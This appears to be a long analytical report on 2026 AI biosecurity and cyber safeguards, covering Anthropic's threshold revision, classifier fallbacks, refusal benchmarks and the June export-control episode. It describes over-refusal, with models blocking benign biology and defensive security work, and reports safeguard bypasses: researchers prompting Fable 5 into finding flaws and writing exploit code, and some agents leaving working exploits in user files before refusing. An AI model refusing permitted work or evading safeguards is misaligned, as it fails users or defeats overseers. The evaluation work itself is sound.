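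The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the same article, Anthropic accepted in the August report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but found that they don't meet the new threshold. A model that materially raises an expert team's chance of success seems to "significantly help" that team, so Mythos 5 would probably have met the old threshold.

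Anthropic says only that the revision is meant "to better track the threat model of concern". One argument for the change is that almost any good research tool significantly helps a skilled team, so the old wording could cover models that barely change who can build a weapon. The new wording focuses on a specific obstacle, the shortage of experts, and Anthropic can test whether a model helps overcome it with exercises like the one on rice. But it leaves out teams that already have an expert and would finish sooner or fail less often with a model's help. States with weapons programmes are the most likely to have such experts.

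Anthropic added new biology safeguards to Fable 5 even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2, because it thought the model could already replace world-class experts in a few areas. The threshold therefore had little effect on how Anthropic released the model. Still, relaxing the threshold shortly before its best model would have crossed it makes Anthropic look as if it was fitting the rule to the product. The threshold may matter more next time, if the company is less cautious and only the written rule would make it add safeguards.

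Outsiders had little chance to check these judgements. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of the next version, says the company relied largely on subjective evidence. It adds that Anthropic disclosed no independent evaluation of chemical and biological risk, although it had shared a near-final model with outside testers for other risks. The reviewers also wanted Anthropic to give the model more computation in the tests or report how scores change with it, since a model that does badly with little computation might do well with more. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight of the company, can now demand an outside review of the risk reports but hasn't done so.

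### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters and differ only in their safeguards and their users. Anyone could use Fable 5. Mythos 5 went first to vetted organisations that defend important software, with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic planned to give a small number of biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted instead. (Anthropic suspended access to both models for a time in June.)

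Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In the launch post, it said it was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore used classifiers to stop Fable from answering most biology and chemistry questions. When a classifier detected one, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Developers using the API got a refusal with a reason, unless they had arranged for another model to take over.

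The fallback to Opus 4.8 reduced the benefit and the hazard by similar amounts. Opus scored 0.47 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5, and both scores are more than twice the expert average. Sending questions about failed experiments to Opus lowered the accuracy of the answers by nine percentage points for virologists and attackers alike. The gap was probably wider for long research projects, where the new model had its largest lead.

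Anthropic's own announcements described what outside scientists were missing. The company's protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and nine of the 14 proteins they targeted had yielded strong candidates. In blind comparisons, its biologists preferred the model's hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. In a later post, *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic reported results from a combination of Mythos and Opus models and acknowledged that its most capable model still blocked life science research for everyone else.

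Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That average doesn't measure how often scientists encounter one. If 2% of sessions are about biology and the classifiers reroute every one of them, the overall figure could still be above 95%, even though a biologist can't use the model for work.

Anthropic could instead have held the model back until the safeguards were more precise, as it explained two months later in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but this would have delayed it by weeks or months for everyone. Compared with that delay, the block left biologists no worse off, because they would have had the older model for biology either way and could now use the new one to write code. Launching early did create a security risk, since attackers could try to get around the public model's classifiers.

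Besides delay, Anthropic had the option of launching with its own programme for biologists, as it did for software defenders. OpenAI had already opened a biology model to vetted organisations in April. Blocking biology while vetting scientists from the start would have kept the same protection and lost less research. Neither the launch post nor the August post includes an estimate of how much research the block held up.

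The block also did little to stop the most capable attackers. Anthropic thought that a sophisticated, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5 without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the model's parameters. It didn't believe that such states were making this a priority. If it was wrong, the classifiers would have stopped honest biologists and less capable attackers, but not the well-resourced teams that CB-2 is meant to cover.

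### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

In August, Anthropic described four bands of requests that a classifier has to separate, ranging from clearly harmful to clearly harmless. Anthropic blocks the clearly harmful requests and the dual-use requests next to them. As a precaution, the classifier also blocks a third band, the *safety margin*, which contains requests that are very likely harmless. At launch, this margin was so wide that Fable rerouted almost all biology requests.

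It may seem perverse to block something that is probably harmless, but it follows from how unequal the two kinds of mistake are. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is dangerous, $B$ the benefit of answering a harmless one, and $H$ the harm from answering a dangerous one. Answering is worthwhile on average only if $(1-p)B > pH$, which means

$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the harm is 10,000 times the benefit, the model should answer only when the chance of danger is below about one in 10,000. A request that is 99.9% certain to be harmless would fail this test. Because Opus answers the blocked requests, $B$ and $H$ are only the extra benefit and harm from using the better model.

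Nobody knows the real ratio, and the formula counts each request as harmful by itself, although building a weapon would take many answers. If a classifier missed one dangerous request in ten and the misses were independent, a project that needed 20 separate answers would get all of them only about once in $10^{20}$ tries. The misses probably wouldn't be independent, because someone who finds one way past a classifier can use it again. Even so, the number of answers a project needs is a reason for a narrower margin than the formula gives.

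Anthropic's examples show why a more precise classifier can't eliminate the dual-use band. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research that isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request from such a project can look identical to one from somebody who wants the toxin, and attackers know how to present their work as ordinary research. Better training can move harmless requests out of the safety margin, but it can't help a classifier infer intent when a researcher and an attacker would write the same request.

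### The August update

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed what its biology classifier blocked. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to block and allow, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. Internal and external experts commented on the changes. Anthropic then used the new rules to generate training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

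Patients could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, students could ask about biology, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked on Fable, and Opus 5 now answered them instead. Anthropic says Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update therefore helped the largest group of people with biology questions, but not the researchers who could benefit from the ability measured in the viral shell test.

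The 85% figure measures only the drop in the number of blocked requests. If the June classifier rerouted 1,000 biology requests, ten of them dangerous, the updated classifier would reroute 150 of them. The drop is 85% whether those 150 include all ten dangerous requests, in which case the update has not reduced safety, or only seven, in which case three dangerous requests now reach the stronger model.

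| | Before | After, best case | After, worse case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests rerouted | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fall in fallbacks | | 85% | 85% |

Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish the share of dangerous requests that the classifier missed, before or after the change. A full list of what gets through could help attackers, but a single percentage would give them very little. Without that percentage, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85% came from making the classifier more precise and how much from making it more permissive.

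Evidence from real misuse doesn't settle the question. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Only one of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it was an attempt to copy the model's abilities. That is mildly reassuring, but Fable had been public for less than three months of that period, and the new classifier had been in place for less than four weeks. The report also includes only the most notable cases of misuse that Anthropic noticed.

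### Complaints and verified access

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers at launch, once it emerged that the model would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. This was awkward for Anthropic, which was promoting the model for drug discovery. Besides weakening answers, rerouting can make an analysis hard to reproduce, because it may start on one model and finish on another. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, a guide for life science users of the September models, advises them to record the time and exact model for every fallback, and to repeat any analysis that matters.

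Anthropic didn't dispute the complaints, having expected the block to frustrate legitimate biologists. In August it replied that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, while the loss of help was temporary. It promised to restore that help by vetting users rather than by loosening the classifier further. Vetting is the right way to handle dual-use requests if their wording doesn't reveal who is asking, as the vaccine and venom examples suggest. It also makes Anthropic's approach much more like the one OpenAI took with Rosalind.

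Anthropic vets professionals through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives members access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards on biology. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it kept the restrictions on dual-use biology, and the programme was open by invitation only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 Mythos 5.1 Biology Access*. Requiring an invitation favours scientists the company already knows, and a small university group with a good project may never be invited.

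By the time of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, life science researchers could apply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the model is still limited to vetted organisations because of its strength in biology research and cybersecurity.

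## Tests that score useful answers and dangerous answers separately

Anthropic did not publish the share of dangerous requests that its loosened classifier missed. Outsiders can estimate such a figure by sending a released model a fixed set of harmless and dangerous requests and counting how many of each it answers. Several groups built tests of this kind in 2026. These tests supplement the capability score, which measures what a model can do without safeguards, with the share of harmless requests the system answers and the share of dangerous ones it refuses.

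A single refusal rate isn't enough, because a high rate could mean careful screening or a near-total ban on biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, only the target changed, from an ordinary human protein, to a protein from a serious pathogen, to either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. xAI's Grok 4.20 best separated the levels of risk but ranked only seventh in refusal rate.

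### BioTIER

SecureBio's test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote them by hand, and reviewers had to reach consensus on each one (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). The prompts fall into three tiers, each with a recommendation about access.

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow set of most dangerous topics | Nobody, except vetted researchers who test safeguards |
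| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions close to dangerous topics | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues also want developers to remove top-tier content from training data. They measure a public model by how often it refuses prompts from the first two tiers and how often it answers prompts from the third. Each model gets every prompt ten times. A block by a classifier counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models vote on whether the response contains what the user asked for, so a full answer with a warning still counts as an answer.

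Across 52 models, the refusal rate on hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, and the strictest ones answered fewer. On one dangerous theme, which SecureBio doesn't name, most models answered every prompt. That theme accounted for over 40% of the four strictest models' mistakes.

| System | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
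| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98% or more |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7, early October 2026 | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November 2026 | About 80% | 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October 2026 | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November 2026 | About 99% | 56.7% |

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives Sol a refusal score of 66% on high-risk prompts and notes that the best models refuse over 90%. But this score normally combines two tiers of prompts that SecureBio would treat differently for verified scientists. Under its recommendations, a system for those scientists would refuse all 249 prompts in the top tier and answer all 149 in the second, for a score of about 63%. OpenAI at first released Sol only to a limited set of trusted organisations. If Sol's 66% covers both tiers, the model could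 be close to ideal for vetted biologists, or it could be answering many of the most dangerous prompts. Separate scores for the two tiers would show which is the case.

### Scores that move after release

The last four rows of the table come from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), published on 12 November. SecureBio began regular testing after it repeated the test on four models in July and found that three had changed a lot within weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20's from 80% to 68%. Gemini had at first declined in its own words, but almost all of its later refusals were classifier blocks, so Google had probably added a new layer of protection. A system card describes safeguards around the day of release, so its numbers may be wrong by the time a customer or regulator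 uses them a month later.

The jump for Claude Opus 5.5 is the most informative change. In one week it began answering about 28 more of the 144 benign prompts, with almost no change in its refusals of hazardous ones. This shows that the classifier became more precise rather than merely more permissive, at least for direct questions of the kind BioTIER contains. Outsiders couldn't tell which of the two had happened after Anthropic's August update.

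It was still refusing more than four benign prompts in ten. In the summer, when the lowest score was 76.3%, Marshall and colleagues had called over-refusal a minority problem. That now looks too optimistic for the most restricted models. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that in September Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis, while all four of the open-weight models the blogger tried answered it. This is only one anecdote, but it is consistent with the October score.

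A score for the whole system also doesn't show which layer refused. Before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested whether the model would help get dangerous DNA orders past screening software. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of them. With the full safeguards on, the refusal rate was 100% throughout, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the problem. The model's own refusals matter because an attacker may defeat a classifier, and OpenAI may turn one off for trusted users.

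### Agents and hidden hazards

BioTIER's prompts ask for dangerous things more or less openly. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests AI agents on requests that look like normal laboratory work. Its 61 routine tasks come from published research, and its 46 "red-team" tasks are invented, with a hazard hidden in the attached data. In one red-team task, the user wants to produce a protein that can be identified as a toxin only from the attached sequence file. In the harmless routine counterpart, the user openly mentions a snake toxin but wants molecules that bind to it, as antivenom researchers do.

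The team tested 16 systems, each combining a model with the software that runs it as an agent. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across systems, so the systems differed mainly in how much they refused and hardly at all in how well they chose what to refuse. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had looked at the files. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

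A low score on the red-team tasks can also mean that a model didn't recognise the toxin. The benchmark therefore measures capability and caution together, and a more capable model may become safer on it just by understanding more. Some newer evidence supports this. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. LatchBio, which co-developed the benchmark, found that nearly all of these refusals came from the model's own reasoning about the files, and that the model had improved significantly over earlier versions of Grok 4.6.

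xAI stresses that no other tested system scored above 50% on both measures. That is a low bar, since a system that refused requests by coin toss would get 50% on each. A simple way to allow for this is to calculate

$$J = \text{share of dangerous requests refused} + \text{share of harmless requests answered} - 1$$

A system that refuses everything, answers everything or refuses at random scores 0, and one that sorts perfectly scores 1. Grok 4.6 scores 0.24. It may be the best system on this test, but it misses two in five hidden hazards and fails to complete a third of legitimate work.

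### CyberDualEval and the work left for an attacker

In cybersecurity, an answer about a software flaw can be a harmless explanation or a working attack. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) makes three requests about each of 430 known vulnerabilities. The first is to find and explain the flaw. The second is to write a *proof of concept*, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, which might just crash the program. The third is to write an exploit.

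Proofs of concept are difficult to classify because defenders use them to reproduce a reported flaw and check that a repair works, but some are nearly attacks. Three security experts therefore gave each one a Task Weaponization Score, which estimates how much work it would take to turn a correct, minimal answer into an attack.

| Score | What the answer provides | Who could turn it into an attack | Tasks |
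| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw is real | An expert exploit developer | 99 |
| 2 | A limited effect that helps a later attack | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | 58 |
| 3 | A dangerous capability that still needs engineering | An experienced offensive security engineer | 80 |
| 4 | Direct misuse, or misuse after trivial changes | A competent engineer or basic operator | 193 |

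Saebo and colleagues set the cutoff between safe and risky at between 2 and 3. They also report results for other cutoffs, because a developer may tolerate more or less risk. At every cutoff, they count explanations as safe and exploits as risky.

To check the scale, the researchers asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. At level 4, the proof of concept raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 15 successes in 27 tasks to 26, and MiMo V2.6 Pro from 21 to 26. At level 3, it raised MiMo from 11 in 24 to 18, but DeepSeek only from 14 to 17. Both models also needed far less computation at these two levels. This is good evidence that a level 4 answer leaves little work to do. The evidence for a line between levels 2 and 3 is thinner, because DeepSeek's three extra successes could easily be luck and there were only 25 tasks at the two lower levels.

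The ten models made little use of such distinctions. Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept, including all 157 on the safe side of the line. Such refusals have already hindered defenders. Saebo and colleagues recall that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, leading models refused to help with the defence, so the company switched to open-weight models.

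The benchmark's main metric, "refusal quality", has the same formula as $J$. A crude rule that answers every request for an explanation and refuses everything else, whatever the vulnerability, would score 0.733. GPT-6 Astra came closest to that figure, with 0.724.

Two other models had nearly equal combined scores but behaved differently. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.555, refused every risky request and many safe ones. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.554, answered more of both kinds. It completed 21.6% of the risky tasks whose results the team could check. A software company short of security staff might well prefer Opus, while a security agency would surely prefer Sol.

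Compliance also doesn't measure usefulness. Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.6% of safe requests, the lowest share of any model, but 78.1% of its answers were correct, compared with 60.3% for Opus 4.8. The capability score is therefore still needed alongside the other two.

### Choosing between two pairs of scores

Suppose two systems get the same capability score, and each month they receive 100,000 harmless biology requests and 10 dangerous ones.

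| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability score | 60% | 60% |
| Dangerous requests refused | 95% | 72% |
| Harmless requests answered | 75% | 98% |
| $J$ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 25,000 | 2,000 |
| Dangerous requests answered, on average | 0.5 | 2.8 |

Compared with B, system A blocks 23,000 more harmless requests and stops 2.3 more dangerous ones. That is 10,000 harmless requests blocked for each dangerous answer prevented, so A is the better choice only if one dangerous answer does more harm than blocking 10,000 harmless requests. If dangerous requests were ten times as common, that number would fall to 1,000, and some people who preferred B would have reason to switch to A. The tests don't measure how harmful each error is or how many attackers there are, so their scores alone can't determine which system is better.

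Using a combined score like $J$ still involves that judgement, because the score gives both percentages equal weight. In this example, that treats one dangerous answer as exactly as bad as 10,000 blocked requests. xAI states openly that it considers the risk from over-refusal "as equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". It can hardly mean that each mistake matters equally, because then a system with no safeguards, which would make only ten mistakes a month, would beat both A and B.

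Another approach is to first limit how often safeguards interfere with legitimate requests. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) sets the limit at 20%, then tests whether safeguards still catch dangerous requests more often than harmless ones. Two policies built around a Claude Opus model did so on new prompts, but neither stayed within the limit. In an earlier test with a different set of legitimate questions, Anthropic's own safeguards blocked 33.1% of those sent to Opus 4.8, and nothing a customer adds afterwards can unblock them. Someone still has to justify the 20% figure, but a limit like this is easier to debate in public than a number for how bad a catastrophe would be.

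### Where the labels break down

All these scores depend on people having sorted the requests correctly. In CyberDualEval, two experts who rated the same task gave it the same score 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. Because they disagreed on safe versus risky in about one comparison in six, a difference of a few hundredths between two models' refusal quality scores means little. BioTIER includes only prompts on which its reviewers agreed, but real users also send prompts that reviewers would disagree on.

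Experts agree more when they are asked narrower questions. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had three specialists rate answers to dangerous scientific questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the specialists scored only 0.568 for overall harmfulness, but 0.811 for how workable the answer was and 0.768 for how much it added to public knowledge. Apparently they saw much the same facts but weighed them differently when judging overall harm.

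Some low scores reflect a developer's policy rather than a model's error. BioTIER's benign tier deliberately includes harmless questions close to dangerous topics, and these fall within Anthropic's safety margin. A developer that blocks such questions on purpose will look inaccurate on this test, because its makers think everyone should get an answer to them.

It is also impossible to tell from a prompt alone who sent it. Saebo and colleagues added a short statement of the user's purpose to 50 tasks without changing the tasks themselves. Opus 5.5 then answered fewer safe requests, while GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky ones fell from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%. Neither reaction makes sense if the statement can't be checked. Identity checks help with the middle tier of BioTIER, but as Marshall and colleagues point out, people share credentials, and confirming who a user is doesn't establish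 what they intend. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This is a sensible use of account information, but a tester with an ordinary account sees only one of the model's several refusal rates.

Answers that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. BioTIER sends one message at a time, so it can't detect a project spread over many. Li and colleagues try to account for this risk by rating how hard it would be to assemble scattered public facts into the form the model gives, because the assembly may be the dangerous part. Saebo and colleagues tested the risk directly by letting GPT-5.6 Terra carry its work from the explanation through to the exploit. Its success on risky tasks rose by six percentage points, and its refusals of them fell by about four. One run on 50 tasks is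 too little to establish the size of the effect.

A test can record a refusal even when the user has received help. In 12 CyberDualEval cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra left a working proof of concept or exploit in the user's files before the refusal.

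## Anthropic's vulnerability-finding models and the US order of June 2026

CyberDualEval scores three kinds of answer separately: an explanation of a software flaw, a demonstration of it, and a working attack. During 2026 Anthropic had to decide which of these to offer the public. In April it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, largely because the model was so good at producing working attacks. In June the US government put export controls on two successors after researchers got the publicly available one to find flaws despite its safeguards. By September Anthropic was letting anyone use its best public model to look for flaws in source code, but not to build attacks.

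### From a flaw to an attack

A software vulnerability is a mistake that lets someone make a program do something it shouldn't. Maintainers who want to repair the mistake and attackers who want to use it both have to find it first.

The next step is a proof of concept, which may only crash the program. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept doesn't show that an attacker could do any harm. To do harm, the attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain something, such as the ability to run programs on the victim's machine. The exploit has to defeat the defences in browsers and operating systems that are meant to stop a crash from turning into a takeover.

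Finding a flaw can be much easier than exploiting it. Two of the flaws Mythos Preview found were much more useful for repair than for attack. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many online services use to handle video. It could crash FFmpeg, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, thought it would be hard to turn into a functioning exploit. The other was in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, and the model could not produce a working exploit for it.

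Of the three skills, exploit-building favors attackers the most, because they need exploits and maintainers usually don't. Some defenders need the skill too, such as the penetration testers companies hire to attack their own systems.

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes how a published fix can point attackers to the flaw during the "patch gap", the time before the fix is installed everywhere. Suppose, hypothetically, that the share of machines without the fix halves every ten days, so that after $t$ days it is $2^{-t/10}$. An attacker who needs 30 days to build an exploit would find 12.5% of the machines still exposed, while one who needs a single day would find 93% exposed. Faster exploit-building could therefore do damage even if defenders found every flaw first.

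### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its best public model, Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. As long as that was true, releasing a better model favoured defenders. That changed with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
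| Fully patched open-source targets taken over | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: 898 flaws in widely used software | 15 | 157 |

Opus 4.6 needed several hundred attempts for its two Firefox exploits. The second row comes from a test in which each model had one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview produced 595, a little over twice as many. Only Mythos Preview took full control of a target.

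Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. This evidence of uplift is anecdotal, and engineers at an AI company are not typical novices.

Anthropic decided to limit the release before it had all these figures. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public exploit test was hard enough for the model in April, and the last two rows of the table date from May. The company instead relied on the model's search for unknown flaws in real software. With this method, unlike a fixed test, the model can't have seen the answers in training, and somebody can repair every flaw it finds.

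Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at patching flaws. OpenAI could hope to improve a model at drug discovery without improving its virology, but it is harder to see how a developer could make a model much better at understanding code without also making it better at exploiting flaws in it.

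Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They compared language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what crashes it. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. The worry in April was that attackers might make better use of the models than defenders during the transition. Limiting access was meant to give defenders a head start. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this strength to become widely available within six to 12 months.

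### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

Anthropic gave defenders the head start through a programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which names launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners could use the model to read source code, test finished programs and attack their own systems, so they had access to its offensive skills too.

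The programme found flaws quickly and cheaply. One of the earliest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview had discovered over 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. The reports also seem to be good. Contractors checked 198 of them by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

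Repairs have been much slower. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Anthropic had found. In November, the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws discovered by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% therefore had a recorded fix seven months after the launch.

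The April and November figures have different denominators, since the first covers everything the model had found and the second covers what was in the ledger. The ledger may also lag behind the repairs, or leave out work that partners do on their own products. But bookkeeping is unlikely to explain a rate as low as 4%. Repairs take time because somebody has to check each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Anthropic also takes time to have human experts validate the most severe findings before it sends them, so that maintainers don't get more reports than they can handle.

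Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws. Clubic, a French technology site, put the share at about 1.4% in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The share had barely changed from the year before, but the number of recorded flaws had more than doubled to over 100,000. The number of exploited flaws therefore also doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400, and attackers may still exploit some of the newest ones. The figures don't show whether AI helped the attackers.

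The low share also reduces the expected benefit of each repair. If it applied to Anthropic's ledger, attackers would eventually exploit about 71 of the 5,083 flaws, and 217 repairs chosen at random would have fixed about three of those. The real benefit is probably larger, because maintainers can start with the worst flaws and the ledger may contain an unusual number of serious ones. Still, the number of flaws found is a poor measure of what Glasswing has achieved. Once similar models are widely available, anyone will be able to search for the remaining flaws, so the head start will have helped only through the repairs people made during it.

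### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers covering both cybersecurity and biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, which did not have the cybersecurity blocks.

Anthropic had tested the safeguards heavily before launch. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. SC Media also reported that a contractor, Trajectory Labs, had tested the same safeguards on Opus 4.8 and exploited a Firefox flaw after five days of work.

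On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to export the Mythos and Fable models or to transfer them to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

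The order did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. American security teams therefore lost access to Mythos 5 too.

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which is a Glasswing partner and sells access to Anthropic's models. They had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards through prompting, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic calls this code a demonstration, while *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) calls it an exploit. The difference matters a good deal for judging the incident, but we can't determine from either label how much work the code left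 for an attacker.

On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

### Two accounts of the bypass

The government's reasons are harder to establish than Anthropic's because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, the government didn't publish the order when it issued it. The known details come from officials speaking to reporters and from accounts of the two letters.

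According to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an official told Axios that the administration had pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that Anthropic had declined. The official said the order came after another company claimed to have jailbroken the Mythos model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency shared the concern about jailbreaks.

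Cyber Security News reports that the letter's legal ground was a rule allowing the department to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk of a technology being diverted to a foreign military-intelligence user. The rule fits the problem poorly because it covers only foreign persons, and American criminals could use a jailbroken Fable 5 as well as foreign intelligence services could.

Anthropic replied with an argument about marginal risk. It tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify them too. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the bypass therefore gave an attacker nothing new, and export controls on Fable couldn't keep foreigners from a capability that a Chinese model already offered.

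On the published evidence, this is the better argument about what the Amazon researchers obtained. If they had unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities, the report would probably contain something that weaker models couldn't do, and none of the published accounts describes such a result. The Commerce Department issued the order, but Anthropic says that researchers at the department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

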